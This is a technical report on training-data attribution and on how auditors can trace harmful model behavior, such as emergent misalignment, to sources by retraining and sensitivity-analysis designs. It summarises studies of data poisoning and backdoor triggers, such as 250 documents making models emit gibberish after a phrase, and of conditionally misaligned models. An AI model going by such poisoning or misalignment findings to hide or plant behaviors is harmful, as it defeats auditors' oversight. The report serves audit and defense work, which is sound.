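$$k\le\frac{1}{2\delta C},\qquad C=\frac{1}{1-h_{\max}},$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the highest leverage of any example and δ is the largest overlap between any two. For random data with $n$ examples and $d$ features, δ is small, and the bound allows groups of roughly $n/\sqrt d$ examples. For the six points, δ is 0.49 and $C$ is 1.96, so the bound is 0.52 and covers no removal at all. A few near-duplicates in a large dataset can have the same effect, because δ depends on the worst pair.

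Rescaling is more useful when one example matters a lot on its own. Rubinstein and Hopkins gave the wrong label to images from the test set of a truck and car classifier and added them to the training data. The rescaled scores predicted the effect of removing a poisoned image much better than plain influence did. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the method to be a secure general defense against poisoning, because an attacker could, for instance, insert two copies of the image, which would partly mask each other.

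*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* instead approximates the change in the parameters to second order in the weight of the whole group. A group's estimated effect is then no longer the sum of its members' effects, because the second-order term depends on how their curvatures and gradients combine. The derivation assumes that the third derivative of the loss is small. In a logistic regression on 10,000 synthetic examples, the second-order estimates followed the results of retraining more closely than first-order ones did, but the groups were random.

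For the far pair, the second-order estimate is −0.076, close to the rescaled one. It keeps only the first two terms of the correction series from the nine-copy model, which here is $1+0.98+0.98^2+\dots$ and adds up to 51. Getting within 10% of the true value would take more than a hundred terms. A second-order correction is accurate when a group supplies a small part of the curvature in its direction, but then the first-order estimate is already fairly good.

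### A pairwise term for the target

Heo and colleagues leave the predicted parameter movement as it is and expand the measured output to second order. Let $H_\phi$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the output $\phi$ with respect to the parameters. Their estimate of the effect of removing group $S$ is

$$\hat\Delta(S)=-\sum_{i\in S}I_i+\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}\kappa_{ij},$$

$$\kappa_{ij}=u_i^{\top}H_\phi u_j,\qquad u_i=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^*).$$

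The first sum is the ordinary additive prediction. The vector $u_i/n$ is the predicted change in the parameters from removing example $i$, and $\kappa_{ij}$ measures how much the changes for examples $i$ and $j$ align in the directions where the output curves. If the output is a loss that curves upward, $\kappa_{ij}$ is positive when removing either example moves the parameters in the same direction. Removing both then raises the loss by more than the separate effects suggest, or lowers it by less. If the two removals move the parameters in opposite directions, $\kappa_{ij}$ is negative.

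The terms with $i=j$ correct the estimates for individual examples, so only those with $i\ne j$ are interactions. Adding up the group's vectors $u_i$ and multiplying $H_\phi$ on both sides by the total gives the sum over all pairs, including $i=j$, without computing each pair separately.

The interaction-aware estimate still uses the influence function to estimate how far the parameters move. Suppose the output in the six-point example is the squared error on a test point at $x=1$, $y=0$, which is $\theta^2$. Removing both far points changes θ from 0.961 to −1, so the error rises by 0.077, but the interaction-aware estimate is a fall of 0.072. Its pairwise term has the right curvature but adds only 0.0015, because it squares an estimated movement in θ that is fifty times too small.

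In less extreme cases the term can help a great deal. Heo and colleagues tested it against retraining in six settings:

- logistic regression on MNIST;
- a small neural network on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), a dataset on the strength of concrete and one on the symptoms of Parkinson's disease;
- a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10.

In each setting they built 50 groups, each containing a random training example and the 399 others (99 for the small concrete dataset) for which the model's outputs were most similar. They then retrained without each group and measured the change in average test loss.

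The estimate had a higher rank correlation with retraining than plain influence did in all six settings, by up to 0.67. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as plain influence. With 50 groups, the rank correlation between unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so chance could explain a small gain but is very unlikely to explain the largest one. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, the correlation may have arisen partly because larger groups had larger effects. That could not have happened here, because all groups within a setting were the same size.

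The second-order correction to the parameter movement did worse in these tests. Its results were unstable, and adding it to the interaction-aware estimate either barely changed the correlation or lowered it substantially. Heo and colleagues suggest that a neural network's trained parameters may not change smoothly with the data weights, whereas the loss is a smooth function of the parameters.

This test is much better evidence about chosen groups than an LDS would be, but it covers only one way of choosing them. Images with similar model outputs often share a class and a level of confidence, but they may have different origins, and most are not near-copies. The test also measured only ranking, so the estimated effect sizes may still be far from the true ones.

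### Choosing data with the pairwise term

Heo and colleagues also used their estimate to select training data. When examples are added rather than removed, only the first-order term changes sign. They built a training set one example at a time, each time adding the candidate with the largest predicted improvement given the examples already chosen. Candidates similar to earlier choices get a penalty, which keeps the selection varied.

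On MNIST, when the selected set was small, additive scores picked images from only a few digit classes, and models trained on those images did worse than models trained on randomly chosen ones. The pairwise term kept the classes as balanced as random choice did and gave a lower test loss.

The larger experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a random 5% of these and used the resulting model to compute the scores. For each of seven tasks, they then selected 13,534 examples (another 5%), fine-tuned the original model on that selection alone and tested it. One task, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems.

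| How they chose the training data | GSM8K, % correct | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.8 | 63.0 |
| Additive influence | 19.4 | 57.3 |
| Influence with the pairwise term | 52.7 | 66.9 |
| Similarity of gradients | 41.8 | 61.2 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 58.0 | 61.8 |

The additive and interaction-aware selections used the same gradients and the same starting model, so the pairwise term accounts for the 33-point difference on GSM8K. Including that term added less than a minute of computation per task. The interaction-aware method did best on five of the seven tasks and beat random choice on all seven.

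The results do not show that the estimates predict the effect of removing data, because nobody compared a predicted change with a measured one. The scores describe small changes around a model trained on a random sample, while the final model was trained from the original Llama on only the selected examples. A penalty on similar examples could produce a more useful training set even if the predicted effects were very inaccurate. The two similarity methods based on hidden states and text embeddings do not estimate removal effects, and they gave the best results on GSM8K.

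### Beyond pairs

Pairwise terms computed at the full training set cannot detect redundancy among three or more documents. Suppose that any one of $m$ documents is enough for a behavior, so that

$$f(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-x_i).$$

At the full training set, every derivative of this function that involves fewer than $m$ documents is zero. For the two password documents in the earlier example, the mixed second derivative was −1, which revealed the interaction. With three copies, the first and mixed second derivatives are all 0, so a second-order estimate predicts that removing all three will change nothing. The earlier example with ten documents and a threshold has the same problem, because removing any four leaves the behavior intact.

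The interaction order rises further when a behavior needs several facts and each fact has several sources, as in the earlier two-fact example. Heidari and colleagues prove that the highest-order interaction then involves every source of every fact, so two facts with three sources each give an interaction among all six sources. Listing all such interactions is infeasible for a large dataset, since 100,000 documents contain about 10⁴³ groups of ten. The tensor networks that Heidari and colleagues use avoid this list by using products with one factor for each group of training data, but fitting those factors requires retraining many models.

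A pairwise datamodel fitted to random subsets can still capture some of this redundancy, because many of those subsets already lack one or more of the sources, which makes the remaining ones matter more. This is consistent with the arithmetic task, where adding pairs lowered the error on removing all sources of a step from 2.74 to 2.13. A pairwise term computed at the full training set contains no information from such subsets.

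Local approximations can also fail when the output is smooth. In the earlier log-odds example, a behavior's log-odds are 9 with all ten documents in the training set, and removing each document lowers them by 2. A first-order expansion of the probability around the full set predicts that removing all ten will lower the probability by 0.0025. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted drop to 0.027, but the actual drop is more than 0.999.

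## What can a safety auditor conclude from attribution scores?

Suppose an auditor finds that a language model gives dangerous advice, runs an attribution method over the model's training data, and gets a list of high-scoring documents, most of them from one website. The auditor might conclude that these documents contributed to the behavior, that removing them would end it, that no other source matters, or that a low-scoring website is harmless. Each claim needs different evidence, and the scores support some much better than others.

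### Four claims an audit might make

Let $f(T)$ be the rate of the bad behavior after training on the set of documents $T$. Let $D$ be the full training set and $S$ the documents or source that the claim is about.

| Claim | What has to be true | What could overturn it | Retraining that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| These documents contributed | $f(T\cup S)>f(T)$ for at least one realistic set $T$ of other data | A wrong derivative, or a score that reflects shared wording or topic | Removing $S$ lowers the rate more than removing the same amount of random data, or adding $S$ to other data raises it |
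| Removing them would end the behavior | $f(D\setminus S)$ is close to zero | Extrapolating too far, or redundant documents outside $S$ | Several runs without $S$, tested in many contexts |
| No other source matters | Whether or not $S$ is present, changing the other data leaves the rate the same | Redundant sources, or relevant data that nobody scored | Many runs that vary the other data, some with $S$ and some without |
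| This source is harmless | $f(T\cup S)\le f(T)$ for every realistic $T$ | Redundancy, a threshold, or a test that misses the behavior | Runs that add $S$ to training sets from which other likely causes are missing |

A few retraining runs can settle whether the documents contributed to the behavior and whether removing them ends it. The documents contributed if they make a difference in at least one realistic training set, and whether removing them ends the behavior depends on a single training set, $D\setminus S$. But the claims that no other source matters and that a source is harmless cover every realistic training set, so one run can refute them but no practical number of runs can prove them.

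In the earlier password example, both duplicates have a local score of zero, although both contributed and neither is harmless.

### Did these documents contribute?

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., Anthropic, 2023) applied influence functions to the outputs of large pretrained models, including role-playing. The researchers found that influence fell to almost zero when a training document had the key phrases in the opposite order. They did not retrain the models without the documents with the highest influence scores. They also left fine-tuned models for later work, although Anthropic's alignment methods rely on fine-tuning.

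*If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, a blog post that draws on Grosse's views, found almost no outside evidence at the time that the scores predict how a neural network depends on its data. Researchers had mostly noted that the top examples looked reasonable, or used scores to find mislabeled images. A later addition mentions one success. As the finding about word order suggests, language models trained on "A is B" do not learn "B is A". This result supports a general pattern in the scores, but an auditor needs evidence about particular documents.

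More recent studies have retrained models. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) used attribution scores to filter out data that makes models easier to jailbreak or causes gender bias. Models retrained on the remaining data were safer.

Much of the other work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting.

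Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, because all of their training examples were bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice and asked it 44 questions. Another model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained with 12 combinations of random seed and data order.

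| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | barely changed |
| Highest-scoring | about 40% |
| Lowest-scoring | almost 55% |

The comparison with random removal matters because removing any data also shortens training. Repeating some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference. So there is good evidence that the high-scoring examples contributed, although removing them had an effect of only about five percentage points.

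Documents may have contributed to a behavior even if removing them has no effect, because other documents may have taken their place. An auditor can test for this by adding the documents to data that does not produce the behavior. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran this test on refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone did not make their model refuse more often, but refusals returned when they added the quarter of the full dataset that scored highest for refusal. The scores came from a language model that read each document and from a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations), not from an influence function, but the same test works for any score.

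### Would removing them end the behavior?

Removing documents that contributed to a behavior often weakens it without ending it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an example in training data with no planted documents. OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It complied mainly when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's researchers ranked the 378,000 pairs with a probe, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the training, which reduced harmful responses by 63%. Twenty language models had written the responses in these pairs, and leaving out data from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%.

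An auditor could fairly conclude that the 30,000 pairs contributed to the behavior, but not that removing them ends it, since more than a third of the original rate remained after their removal.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports similar limits. The company, which sells the tool, traced two other behaviors to clusters of preference data: inventing web links and praising users who ask nonsensical physics questions. Its interventions only partly reduced these behaviors, but they removed a planted one, mentioning goblins, which had appeared in about half of the model's responses. A planted behavior has a known and limited set of causes, so removing one is weak evidence that the interventions would remove behaviors that arise from ordinary data.

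Rosser and Lee had less success with ordinary behaviors. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviors that became more common, such as presenting both sides of an issue. For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that scored highest and retrained. Apart from refusal, this generally did no better than removing random examples, whichever attribution method they used. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the highest-scoring 10% did not make the model use them less often.

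Another test mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, so the cause of the model's behavior was known. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky examples left | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 1,942 | 6.1% |
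| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0.0% |
| Known source labels | 0 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC, the influence method, removed 71% of the risky examples but lowered the misalignment rate by only about a third. With 800 responses per model, the resulting rate is about one standard error below the rate after random removal. The activation method left more risky examples in place, yet it resulted in half the misalignment rate of EK-FAC, though differences between training runs may account for some of the gap. An auditor therefore cannot infer the effect of a removal from the share of bad documents it removes.

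Removing training data has worked much better for knowledge of a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without text related to hazardous biology. Their stronger filter rejected documents containing at least two terms from a long list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models knew far less about the subject but were about as capable in other areas. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, they still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model after further training on 300 million tokens of biology papers.

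This filter used no attribution scores. O'Brien and colleagues chose documents by subject and deliberately removed too many, at both stages of training. As a result, few redundant sources could have survived. Rosser and Lee removed a similar share of their data, but only from the last stage, and they chose which data to remove by its estimated effect. The results may also differ because the first study targeted knowledge and the second targeted habits, which a model can pick up from data on almost any subject.

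Even then, whether the problem is gone depends on how one measures it. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien adds in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that Anthropic got similar results from filtering, while OpenAI got negative results that are hard to reconcile with the others.

A narrow test can also make a behavior seem to have disappeared. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of harmful fish recipes and ordinary recipes for other dishes. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the model appeared aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. These answers became more common as the harmful share rose from 10% to 30%. An auditor who removed some of the harmful recipes, retrained, and asked only the standard questions could wrongly conclude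 that the misalignment was gone.

### Does any other source matter?

An auditor can score only the data they have, which often comes from one stage of training. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned their model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, most of the behaviors they were studying still appeared. They suggest that the evidence for each behavior may be spread thinly across almost all of the data, or that the model may have learned the behavior earlier, so that any training as an assistant brings it out. The earlier training did include similar instructions and conversations. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before that stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the behavior of telling users that their feelings are valid.

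Under either explanation, an auditor who blamed a few hundred high-scoring documents and ruled out everything else would be wrong. If the model learned the behavior before fine-tuning, the auditor would miss its main cause even with perfect scores for the fine-tuning data.

Lists of high-scoring documents are also incomplete. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30–55% of cases. They also cite work on 15 grammatical patterns, where removing influential sentences that did not contain the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. A search for documents that display a behavior would miss indirect sources like these influential sentences.

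Different attribution methods produce different lists of influential training examples. Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary influence functions with a version that targets a direction in the model's activations, such as one associated with "evil" responses. On three of their four datasets, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using a single family of methods may give an incomplete view of data influence. Agreement between methods would be reassuring, but methods that all use first-order approximations at the same model can miss the same effects.

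To support the claim, an auditor would have to vary the remaining sources and find that the behavior does not change. In sensitivity analysis terms, the remaining sources would need a small total Sobol index. Even then, the result would support the claim only at the removal rates tested.

### Is a low-scoring source harmless?

Paulo and colleagues conclude that "low-influence samples are not harmless samples". After they trained a model on a low-scoring 5% of the wrong career advice, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Before fine-tuning, it gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. Training on a random 5% made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all of the advice.

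The figures also imply a large interaction. If the examples are split at random into five equal groups, removing any one group barely changes the misalignment rate, so the five separate effects add up to roughly zero. Removing all five leaves the original model, whose rate is below 5% instead of about 45%. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is therefore about −40 percentage points. An auditor who judged each group by its removal effect would call all five harmless.

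A few examples seemed close to harmless. When Paulo and colleagues trained on the lowest-scoring 1%, repeated to keep the number of training steps the same, misalignment barely increased, while the highest-scoring 1% produced most of the full effect. But an auditor would usually want to clear much more than 1% of the data, and this result does not show what the lowest-scoring examples do in combination with others.

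Thresholds cause a similar problem. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning tests, the number of documents also mattered more than their share of the data.

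An auditor therefore can't dismiss a source just because it supplies a tiny fraction of the data. Removal effects can also mislead. If a model trained on 500 such documents and half of them came from one source, removing that source would leave 250, which is still enough to produce the behavior. The removal effect would be small, even though that source alone could have produced the behavior. Souly and colleagues did not compute attribution scores or test document counts between 100 and 250, so the effect may increase gradually over that range.

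Emergent misalignment may depend on the share of bad data as well as the amount. In Rosser and Lee's test, 163 risky examples among almost 6,000 harmless ones produced no misalignment, while Paulo and colleagues produced it with about 295 examples and no harmless data. The two studies differ in their data and questions, and the 163 examples were those a judge had failed to flag, so they may have been unusually mild. Auditors have no basis yet for setting a safe number or percentage of bad examples for a new behavior.

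Retraining on a source by itself is not always enough to rule it out as a cause. In the earlier example, ten documents produce a behavior only when at least six are present. If five websites supply two documents each, the behavior remains when one website is removed, because eight documents are left, and does not appear when the model is trained on one website, which supplies only two. Every website passes both tests, although together they cause the behavior. Adding or removing a website changes the outcome only when exactly two of the other four are present.

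A low score should reassure an auditor less when more of the harmful sources are redundant, meaning that other sources can substitute for them. Suppose that 10% of sources are harmful, that 95% of harmless sources get low scores, and that 10% of harmful sources without substitutes get low scores by mistake. If no harmful sources are redundant, a low score reduces the probability that a source is harmful from 10% to about 1%. If half of them are redundant, and redundant ones get low scores as often as harmless sources do, the probability falls only to about 6%. If all of them are redundant, it stays at 10%.

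Scores from a substitute model deserve even less weight. An outside auditor without access to a company's model might compute scores on an open one. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Across different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for wrong advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores also changed OLMo's behavior less than filtering with its own scores.

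### Can scores at least choose what to retrain?

A defender of attribution can accept all of this and reply that nobody should treat the scores as conclusive. *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* suggests using them to form hypotheses about which changes to a dataset would change a model's behavior. A ranking is enough for that. The predicted effect sizes can be wrong because retraining will measure the real effect.

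There is good evidence that attribution scores can rank groups of training documents by their effect on misalignment. Paulo and colleagues sorted incorrect career advice into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. Compared with a random tenth, the highest-scoring group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points and the lowest-scoring group lowered it by about 20. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order. The scores also did better than WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, which suggests they contain information about a document's effect that isn't apparent from its content alone.

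Retraining without the documents lets an auditor check whether they contributed to the behavior and whether removing them would end it. If a document's score was too high, the auditor sees no effect from removing it and drops the claim, having wasted a training run.

If a document's score is too low, the error goes uncorrected because the document never reaches the shortlist and nobody retrains without it. Checking the top of a ranking provides almost no evidence about the bottom. Even a good ranking doesn't imply that the lowest-ranked sources are safe, since it only puts the sources in order. For example, the ten groups of career advice were in nearly the right order, but every example in them was bad advice.

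An auditor can reduce this risk by using more than one method to make the shortlist. A language model that reads documents one at a time gives a document the same score whether or not the training set contains a duplicate, so redundancy doesn't keep it off the shortlist. In Rosser and Lee's test, a language model used this way found 97% of the risky examples. But someone reading the documents would probably not have identified coding problems as a source of political opinions, even though training on them alone brought out the model's liberal lean.

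The compute needed for retraining also limits how far it can be used to check the scores. In the studies of emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned small sets of added parameters on a few thousand examples, so they could do many runs. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, retrained small language models from scratch without the top-scoring text, but only for four generated passages. They call this kind of test intractable in most practical settings. An auditor of pretraining data may therefore have a shortlist of documents but no way to check it, and could then report them only as candidates.

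### What auditors use now

No published system card (the safety report that a developer releases with a model) or outside evaluation appears to base a safety conclusion on attribution scores, and it is unclear whether any regulator would accept them as evidence. Developers do trace behaviors to training data when debugging their own models. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions that in 2025 Anthropic found certain datasets responsible when its model Claude presented details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as if they were real. A developer can change the data and train the model again, which most outside auditors cannot do.

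Some tools trace outputs to documents by finding matching text, without estimating how the documents affected the model. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a public system that searches the OLMo models' complete training data, trillions of tokens, for passages that match a response word for word. A match proves that the text was in the training data, but it does not show that the model would have answered differently without it. The search would also miss a paraphrase of the same document.

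Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote *DataDignity* with auditors in mind. They try to find the document that best supports a response, and they distinguish this from the causal question that influence methods address. They trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, asked the models about facts in the articles, and tested whether a method could find the right article. Their best method placed a correct source among its top ten 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the best existing search method. An auditor who read all ten documents would therefore still have missed the source in almost half of the cases.

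Commercial products already offer attribution for audits. Seekr's *Training data attribution*, the documentation for one such product, recommends using attribution to trace a model's decisions to training data "for compliance and verification". The product labels each example's influence high, medium or low, where low means a minimal contribution to the response, and omits examples it classes as irrelevant. If the labels reflect local scores, two duplicate documents could both be labeled low or omitted, even when the model needed at least one of them to give that response.

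## How could an audit test for interactions with a limited number of retraining runs?

An auditor with a few hundred retraining runs has to choose which training sets to try. Removing only the highest-scoring documents would miss redundant ones, whose scores can be zero. Engineers with slow simulators face the same choice, and they have designs that spread a small number of runs over many inputs. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) used Sobol indices to explain how a trained model responds to its input features. Nobody appears to have published a use of them on training data, so an audit built on these designs would be untested. The closest work is by Heidari and colleagues, who retrained models on subsets of 8 to 24 data groups.

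### From documents to sources

Morris screening takes r(k + 1) runs for k inputs and r trajectories. With a million documents as inputs, a single trajectory would take a million and one training runs. The auditor therefore has to group the data, for example by website, author, topic or date of collection, and treat each group as one input that is either included in the training set or left out.

| Design | Number of runs | Runs for 20 sources |
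|---|---|---|
| Remove each source in turn | k + 1 | 21 |
| Remove each source, and also train on each alone | 2k + 2 | 42 |
| Morris screening with r = 10 | r(k + 1) | 210 |
| Remove each source and each pair | 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 | 211 |
| Sobol indices with N = 500 | N(k + 2) | 11,000 |
| Try every possible training set | 2ᵏ | 1,048,576 |

These counts assume one random seed per training set, so using five seeds would take five times as many runs. Even 11,000 runs may give imprecise Sobol indices, because Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs.

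The choice of groups affects which interactions the audit can miss. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) defines a grouped Sobol index to include the effects of the group's members and the interactions among them. It therefore makes sense to find near-copies and group them before any retraining, so that removing the group reveals their joint effect. But if two documents in a group have opposite effects, those effects can cancel.

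Removing a source also shrinks the training set. The auditor can then train for fewer steps, repeat the remaining data, or add neutral text, and each option measures a slightly different effect of removing the source.

### Four sources, two of them redundant

Suppose that four websites, A to D, supply the data for fine-tuning a model, and that the measured output is the percentage of harmful answers on a fixed test. Without any of the four, the rate is 2%. Either A or B is enough to add 40 points, and having both adds no more than having one. C adds 6 points and D adds nothing. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the weights of A, B and C,

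$$f = 2 + 40\,[1-(1-a)(1-b)] + 6c.$$

The full training set gives a rate of 48%.

| Percentage points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect predicted by the exact derivative | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Removal effect measured by retraining | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Mean elementary effect of adding the source | 20 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of its elementary effects | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

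The local scores are exactly right for each source, but they flag only C. An auditor who removed C would still find a rate of 42%. The elementary effects rank A and B above C, and their large standard deviations are a sign of the interaction.

A pairwise deletion test removes each of the six pairs of sources from the full set, one pair at a time. Removing A and B together lowers the rate by 40 points, although removing either alone has no effect. For every other pair, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. The test takes 11 runs, counting the full set and the four single removals. With so few sources, the auditor could instead try all 16 possible training sets.

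With 20 sources, the pairwise test and ten Morris trajectories take almost the same number of runs but miss different interactions. A shows an effect only if B is absent when A is added or removed, which has a 50% chance of happening in each trajectory. The chance that A never shows an effect is therefore 6% after four trajectories and 0.1% after ten. If any one of three sources is enough for the behavior, removing pairs from the full set has no effect because at least one of the three always remains, while ten trajectories miss a given source only 6% of the time. With five such sources, the chance of a miss rises to 52% because the other four are rarely all absent when a source is added or removed.

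The Morris statistics do not show which source can replace A, but an auditor could work this out from the same runs. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) adds elements in random order and detects redundancy and synergy from how their contributions depend on that order. An auditor could similarly sort A's elementary effects by whether each other source was present. Without noise, the effect is 40 whenever B is absent and 0 whenever B is present. The chance that any of the 18 unrelated sources matches this pattern over ten trajectories is about 2%. With only four trajectories, about one of them would match by chance.

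### Cheaper designs and what can fool them

*Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) reviews designs that need fewer runs, usually because they assume that few inputs matter or that interactions are weak. One such method, group screening, began with pooled blood samples, where one test could clear many people. An audit using this method would remove several data sources together and test them separately only if removing the group changed the output. If one source raises the harmful rate by 10 points and another in the same group lowers it by 10, the group appears to have no effect, and neither source is tested further.

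Sequential bifurcation compares the output with no sources and with all of them, then splits the sources in two and keeps splitting any half that appears to matter. If exactly one of 1,024 sources matters and effects are additive, it finds that source in 12 runs. The method assumes that all effects have the same known sign, since opposite effects could cancel in the first comparison.

Redundancy can make the procedure miss a source even when no effects cancel. In the four-source example, the procedure measures a rate of 2% after training on no sources, 48% on all four, 42% on A and B, 42% on A alone, and 48% on A, B and C. Adding A to nothing raises the rate by 40 points and adding B to A doesn't change it, so the procedure identifies A but not B. Removing A and C, the two sources it identifies, would leave the rate at 42%.

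Woods and Lewis describe a remedy in which each run is paired with its mirror image, where the present inputs are removed and the absent ones are added. For the example, this takes eight runs instead of five. B now appears to have no effect when added to A but a 40-point effect when A is absent. Averaging over each run and its mirror image gives A and B 20 points each, the same as their mean elementary effects.

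A fractional factorial design uses a balanced fraction of all possible training sets. For four sources, it could use the eight sets that contain an even number of sources. This design cannot separate an interaction between A and B from one between C and D. It measures only their sum, so two opposite interactions can cancel. Suppose that A or B alone raises the rate of the behavior by 40 percentage points and having both adds nothing more, while C and D add 40 points only when both are present. The rate is then 2% with no sources, 42% with any two and 82% with all four. An additive model with 20 points per source fits all eight runs perfectly. Yet removing A from the full set has no effect, and removing C lowers the rate by 40 points.

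When an audit can use only a few retraining runs, the most useful design is probably to train on all k sources, on none, on each source alone, and with each source left out in turn, which takes 2k + 2 runs. In the original example, A adds 40 points alone but changes nothing when removed from the full set, so it is redundant. A complementary source would add nothing alone but would matter when removed. The design fails when a source matters only at intermediate amounts of data. In the earlier example of five websites with two documents each, where the behavior needs six documents, training on any one website alone or leaving it out would show no effect.

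Woods and Lewis compared several designs on two artificial functions of 20 inputs. Six inputs matter in one function and ten in the other.

| Design | Runs | Inputs found, of 6 | Inputs found, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 2 trajectories | 42 | 3 | 8 |
| Morris, 4 trajectories | 84 | 5 | 10 |
| Morris, 10 trajectories | 210 | 5 | 10 |
| Each input alone and all but each input | 42 | 6 | 10 |
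| Supersaturated design | 16 | 3 | 6 |

The results for the design with 2k + 2 runs use the more lenient of two thresholds. With the stricter threshold, the design found five and six inputs. When Woods and Lewis changed a function so that three-way interactions offset the main effects of some inputs, the design missed several of those inputs. The supersaturated design, which has fewer runs than inputs, also flagged nine of the ten inputs that did not matter in the second function.

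Designs this small depend on sparsity, the assumption that only a few inputs matter. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026), for example, tests its method on 40 to 200 noisy inputs, of which usually five matter. Sparsity would be a reasonable assumption for a planted backdoor, but a poor one for the ordinary habits that Rosser and Lee studied if the evidence for each habit is spread thinly over most of the data.

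### The random seed as another input

The functions in that comparison had no noise, but two training runs on the same data can give different results. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) accounts for this variation by treating the seed as one more input. The seed then has its own total Sobol index, which covers the noise alone and its interactions with the other inputs (*Global sensitivity analysis for models described by stochastic differential equations*, 2018). *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023) notes that the distance between two seeds has no meaning, and that in many simulators nobody can observe the seed. An alternative is to analyze the average output over seeds. An auditor who controls training can do either, depending on whether the question concerns one model or the training recipe.

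Suppose the rate in the four-source example varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between one run with C and one without it then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the 6-point effect of C could easily be noise. Averaging over five seeds on each side reduces that standard deviation to 1.9 points. The 40-point effect of removing both A and B is obvious from a single run. Noise is therefore less of a problem for finding a large hidden interaction than for measuring a small additive effect.

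Small interactions are harder to measure because each estimate combines four outputs, from training on the full set, without each of the two sources, and without both. With one run per output, the estimate has a standard deviation of 6 points. Among the 190 pairs of 20 sources, the largest estimate would typically be around 15 points by chance alone. A pair that stands out in such a search needs to be retested in runs with new seeds.

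An auditor can measure the noise floor by training repeatedly on the unchanged dataset, and should not interpret differences smaller than it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this by changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the fine-tuned parameters and the order of the data. The variance between training runs was about twice the variance from having a limited number of test questions. An error bar based on the questions alone would therefore have been too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

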